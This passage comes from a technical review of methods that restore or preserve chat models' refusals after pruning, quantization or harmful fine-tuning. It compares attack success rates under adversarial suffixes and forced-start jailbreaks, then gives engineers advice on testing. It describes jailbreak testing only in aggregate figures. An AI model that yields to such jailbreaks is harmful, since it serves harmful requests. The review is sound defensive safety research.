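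Chhabra and Khalili report that AIRD cut attack success rates (ASRs) by up to 41% in relative terms, often from low starting rates. On plain requests, successful attacks on Llama-2 fell from 17 in 100 to 10, which is the 41% reduction. After magnitude pruning, they fell from five to three out of 500 sampled answers, a 40% reduction. At least one of the Llama-3 figures can't be right. It is an 18.4% fall from an ASR of 1% on 100 requests, but a single success could only remain or disappear.

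The test with adversarial suffixes is the most informative, because pruning did the most damage there. Applying the relative reductions to the original rates gives these approximate ASRs:

| Model | Unpruned | Alpaca | Alpaca, then AIRD | Refusals | Refusals, then AIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 9% | 24% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Llama-3 | 1% | 13% | 11% | 4% | 4% |

Calibrating on refusals did about as well as AIRD for Llama-2 and 7 points better for Llama-3, although that difference is slightly less than twice its standard error. Using both added little or no benefit.

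AIRD has little effect on general ability, with no score on five standard tests changing by more than 2 points. It also fills in zeros that pruning created in the two tables. These hold about 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, so overall sparsity would fall from 50% to about 49.5%. Over-refusal is a bigger worry, because adding the refusal direction to these models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, and the reported tests of AIRD don't check whether it does the same.

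AIRD also needs the original model. Anyone who has that model can prune it again with different calibration text, so it is unclear when AIRD would be the better choice.

### Changing the objective

Wee and colleagues' method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), keeps the usual 128 passages of WikiText and changes the quantizer's objective. There was already some reason to expect this to help, since changing the objective in Fair-GPTQ reduced bias more than changing the text did. CAQ is for models that store both weights and activations in 4 bits, which does more damage than storing only the weights in 4 bits.

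CAQ builds on OSTQuant, a method that learns a matrix T for each layer and rewrites the layer's output as

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The two sides are equal at full precision, but a good T evens out extreme values, so rounding does less harm. OSTQuant chooses T to keep the quantized model's predictions close to the original's. CAQ also uses the base model, the version that existed before chat training, and minimises

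loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α KL(base ‖ quantized)

KL measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. To keep training stable, the first term covers only the 500 next tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second covers only the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. In the main experiments, α is 0.75. The final rounding uses GPTQ.

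This loss can exaggerate the differences between the chat model and the base model. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the first has a probability of 50% in the base model and 60% in the chat model. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the quantized model gives that token 90%. Wee and colleagues argue that with α at 1 the best quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but in this example the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. This may be why perplexity rose above 69,000 at that setting when they applied the loss to all tokens. The exaggeration is limited in a real model because T affects only the rounding errors. CAQ could still make an overcautious model refuse more often, so it needs an over-refusal test.

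These are the scores on SafetyBench, where higher is better:

| Model | Chat model, 16-bit | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The extra cost is small. For Llama-2-7B, the process took about 26 minutes on one A100 graphics card, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

The SafetyBench scores are harder to interpret as evidence about refusals, because the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as mental health, privacy and crime. A model can do well on it and still answer harmful requests. On the questions about offensiveness, the base version of Llama-3.1 scored 69.4 and the chat version 56.8, which suggests that higher scores don't simply reflect more safety training. Wee and colleagues report ASRs on AdvBench only for Qwen2-7B, where CAQ did best.

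The gain for Llama-3.1 is probably also somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues tried several values for α and the number of tokens and kept those with the best balance of perplexity and SafetyBench score on that same model. The safety score varied unevenly between 57.0 and 60.1 across the numbers of tokens they tried. The 0.3-point gain for Qwen2 is smaller than the test's sampling error.

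CAQ is still evidence against the view that a calibration set needs safety examples. It gets its information about safety from the difference between the chat and base models rather than from the calibration text. On Wikipedia articles, though, much of that difference is probably in style and format, and it isn't clear why preserving it would protect refusals in particular. The two models should differ more on harmful requests, so safety examples might make CAQ work better. Wee and colleagues leave the effect of other calibration data to future work.

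The choice of quantizer mattered far more than CAQ's new objective. On Llama-3.1, GPTQ alone scored 36.6. QuaRot, which rotates the activations before rounding, scored 54.8, and OSTQuant scored 57.5. None of these three methods has a safety term, and adding CAQ to OSTQuant gained only 2.6 points.

### Harmful requests with a new objective

*Q-realign* changes the data and the objective together. It repairs chat models that lost their refusals during fine-tuning, and does so while quantizing them.

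The method begins with the chat model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer, a simple linear classifier, or probe, learns to tell harmful from benign text using the layer's average activations h:

score = vᵀh + b

A positive score means harmful. Training the probes takes 500 examples of each kind and about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The software then quantizes the fine-tuned model using 150 harmful and 50 benign examples. It learns how to scale the activations and where to clip the weights, and it minimises a different quantity for each kind of example:

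benign: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful: λ log(1 + exp(−(vᵀĥ + b)))

The hats mark quantized values, and λ sets the weight of the harmful examples. The benign part is the usual error in the layer's output. The harmful part is large when the probe fails to classify a harmful example as harmful, and it shrinks as the probe's score rises. With λ at 1, it is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.05 at a score of 3.

Neither change would work alone here. The new part of the objective needs harmful examples to apply to. If those examples were added but the objective stayed the same, the quantizer would be optimized to preserve how the fine-tuned model processes harmful requests, and that model already answers many of them. Chhabra and Khalili could use refusals as ordinary calibration data because their original models still refused.

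After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 44.2% of a set of AdvBench requests. Q-realign, at 8 bits, reduced this to 8.7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The rate of harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Q-realign takes about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights.

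*Q-realign* is a partial exception to the lack of such experiments, because it also varies the share of harmful examples in steps. Lowering the share from 75% to 50% raised the harmful rate from 8.7% to 15.8%. At 100%, nothing in the objective protected ordinary language, and the model wrote incoherent text. But the 75% figure doesn't indicate how many refusals to use with Wanda or GPTQ, because the share in *Q-realign* sets the balance between two competing goals, while every example in those methods serves the same goal.

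The evaluation doesn't cover over-refusal, which seems a likely side effect of pushing activations towards the harmful side of a boundary. At a lower precision, with both weights and activations at 4 bits, the harmful rate fell to 2.9%, but accuracy dropped to 28.4%, close to guessing on a four-option test.

### Retraining after quantization

Chen and colleagues repair the model once quantization is finished. Their method, Q-resafe, gives each prompt to both the original and the quantized model. It treats the original's answer, y₊, as the preferred one and the quantized model's answer, y₋, as the worse one, so nobody has to label anything. It then trains the quantized model to minimise

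−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model under repair assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability before the repair, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls when the original model's answer becomes more likely relative to the quantized model's answer. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

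Q-resafe updates only some of the weights. It ranks them by SNIP, the score that Wei and colleagues used, and trains those with the highest scores. It repeats the scoring every 1,000 steps and rounds each update to the model's low-precision format. The table shows how the result depends on the share of weights updated, for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat repaired with one pass through ordinary conversations:

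| Weights updated | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench (usefulness, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Choosing which weights to update saves time, but Chen and colleagues' results don't show that it matters which ones are chosen. They take the rise to 42.2% in the last row as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is essential, but that row is the model without any repair, and their safest model is the one in which they updated every weight. To show that the choice matters, they would have to compare updating the top 60% of weights with updating a random 60%.

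Other results also suggest that the preference pairs account for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Plain DPO, without any selection of weights, reached an ASR of 1.5% on a model quantized with LLM-QAT and 2.4% on one quantized with QLoRA. Q-resafe reached 1.6% and 2.4%, but needed 1.2 GPU hours in each case, while DPO needed 9.6 and 3.8. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse, with ASRs of 12.4% and 26.9%.

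The repair used ordinary conversations and still restored nearly all refusals, which is more evidence that safety examples aren't always necessary. However, the unrepaired model had probably lost refusals through training as well as rounding, since its ASR and usefulness score almost exactly match those of the QLoRA model from earlier in the same paper. The repaired model's usefulness score also exceeds the original's 6.65, so the repair did more than restore what quantization had removed.

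Q-resafe also helped with quantizers that don't train the model. It lowered the ASR from between 19% and 35% to 5.2% for LLM.int8(), 5.5% for NF4 and 6.0% for FP4, though the starting rates may not be entirely due to quantization. These results suggest that retraining can help when calibration text can't be the cause of the problem.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a version of Q-resafe that involves no training. They scored the original model's weights, kept those with the highest scores at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Averaged over six sampling settings, Llama-2's ASR was 24.6% before quantization, 36.4% with AWQ and 25.0% with the protected weights. Gemma's averages were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%.

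This looks like an almost complete success, but the size of the resulting model is the difficulty. If a share τ of the weights stays at 16 bits, the average is

16τ + 4(1 − τ) = 4 + 12τ bits per weight

Chen and colleagues leave 60% of the weights unrounded unless they state otherwise, and they state no other value for this test. That would average 11.2 bits per weight, so a 7-billion-weight model would take up nearly 10 gigabytes instead of 3.5 at 4 bits. A model with most of its weights unrounded should behave much like the original, regardless of which weights those are. If they left only 1% unrounded, the average would be 4.12 bits and the result would be far more impressive.

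Another reason for doubt is that the 8-bit Llama-2 with protected weights had a lower ASR than the uncompressed model under all six sampling settings. Protecting weights from rounding should at best preserve the original model's behaviour, so something else may have differed between the runs.

Which weights count as critical also depends on the scoring text. When that text is ordinary conversation, SNIP finds weights that matter for ordinary answers, and only some of those will matter for refusals. A natural test would be to score with safety examples instead, which would make the method similar to choosing calibration data for Wanda.

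### Comparing the methods

All six approaches have results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column gives the share of lost safety that each approach recovered. "Damaged" means compressed without the method, except for Q-realign, where the damage came from fine-tuning.

| Method | What it needs | Measure | Original | Damaged | With method | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as calibration data | Harmful requests with refusals | ASR with suffixes | 9% | 24% | 13% | 73% |
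| AIRD | 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests | ASR with suffixes | 9% | 24% | 14% | 67% |
| CAQ | Base model | SafetyBench score | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 73% |
| Q-realign | 150 harmful and 50 benign examples, 1,000 for the probes | Harmful answers | 0% | 44.2% | 8.7% | 80% |
| Q-resafe, retraining | Ordinary prompts, about 1.2 GPU hours | ASR | 0.3% | 42.2% | 1.8% | 96% |
| Q-resafe, protected weights | Text for scoring, more memory | ASR under varied sampling | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 97% |

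Only the first two rows are comparable, because they come from the same pruned model and the same test. The others differ in the cause and size of the damage and in how researchers measured it. CAQ's 73%, for instance, is 0.8 of the 1.1 points lost on a multiple-choice test. Q-realign and the retraining version of Q-resafe started from large losses, both of which came at least partly from training. A fair comparison would start with one chat model and one quantizer, apply each method separately, and test for both refusal and over-refusal.

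### What an engineer can justify now

The first step is to compare the compressed model with its original, because no general measure can replace that test. Kadadekar checked 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and the direction of the relationship differed between models in every one. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that the direction of the change in refusals is also hard to predict. A 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0% at 16 bits, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

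Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size. On average, these hardly changed how often the models complied. The changes caused by real rounding therefore depended on the particular errors each quantizer made, so two files with the same number of bits can behave differently. If a first attempt fails, another quantizer or format may be enough to solve the problem.

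The test should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, and it should use the chat template and decoding settings the model will be deployed with. An 8-bit version makes a good control. In Kaya's forced-start test, 8-bit models received a different label on 3 to 10% of prompts, though their overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points, so a few changed answers are normal.

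For quantization, choosing a mild format is easier to justify than designing a special calibration set. The 4-bit Q4_K_M format in llama.cpp has a good record so far. It changed refusals little in Kadadekar's tests and caused no shift in either of the two models that Kaya found vulnerable to other 4-bit formats. If memory allows, 8 bits is safer still. An engineer who has to use GPTQ or AWQ could reasonably try calibration text in chat format that includes some refusals, but no published result on refusals supports this yet.

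There is enough evidence to include refusals in the calibration data when pruning with Wanda, because adding them takes almost no extra effort and the one direct test showed a benefit. The best proportion of refusals is unknown. A sensible approach is to prune the model twice with the same number of calibration tokens, once with general text and once with an equal mix of general text and safety examples, and keep the mixed version only if it refuses more harmful requests without getting clearly worse at other tasks, including code and long answers.

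Retraining makes sense when a model still fails after these less compute-intensive steps and the original model is available to supply preferred answers. Plain DPO is probably good enough if the extra GPU hours are available. A model that stopped refusing harmful requests during fine-tuning needs this kind of retraining, or a method like Q-realign, from the start.

Anyone who tries several versions should set aside some test prompts for the final choice. On Kaya's 200 development prompts, compliance appeared to rise sharply in a 4-bit Qwen3-4B, by about as much as it fell in Llama-3.2-3B. On 400 new prompts, Qwen's compliance changed by only 3.8 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.
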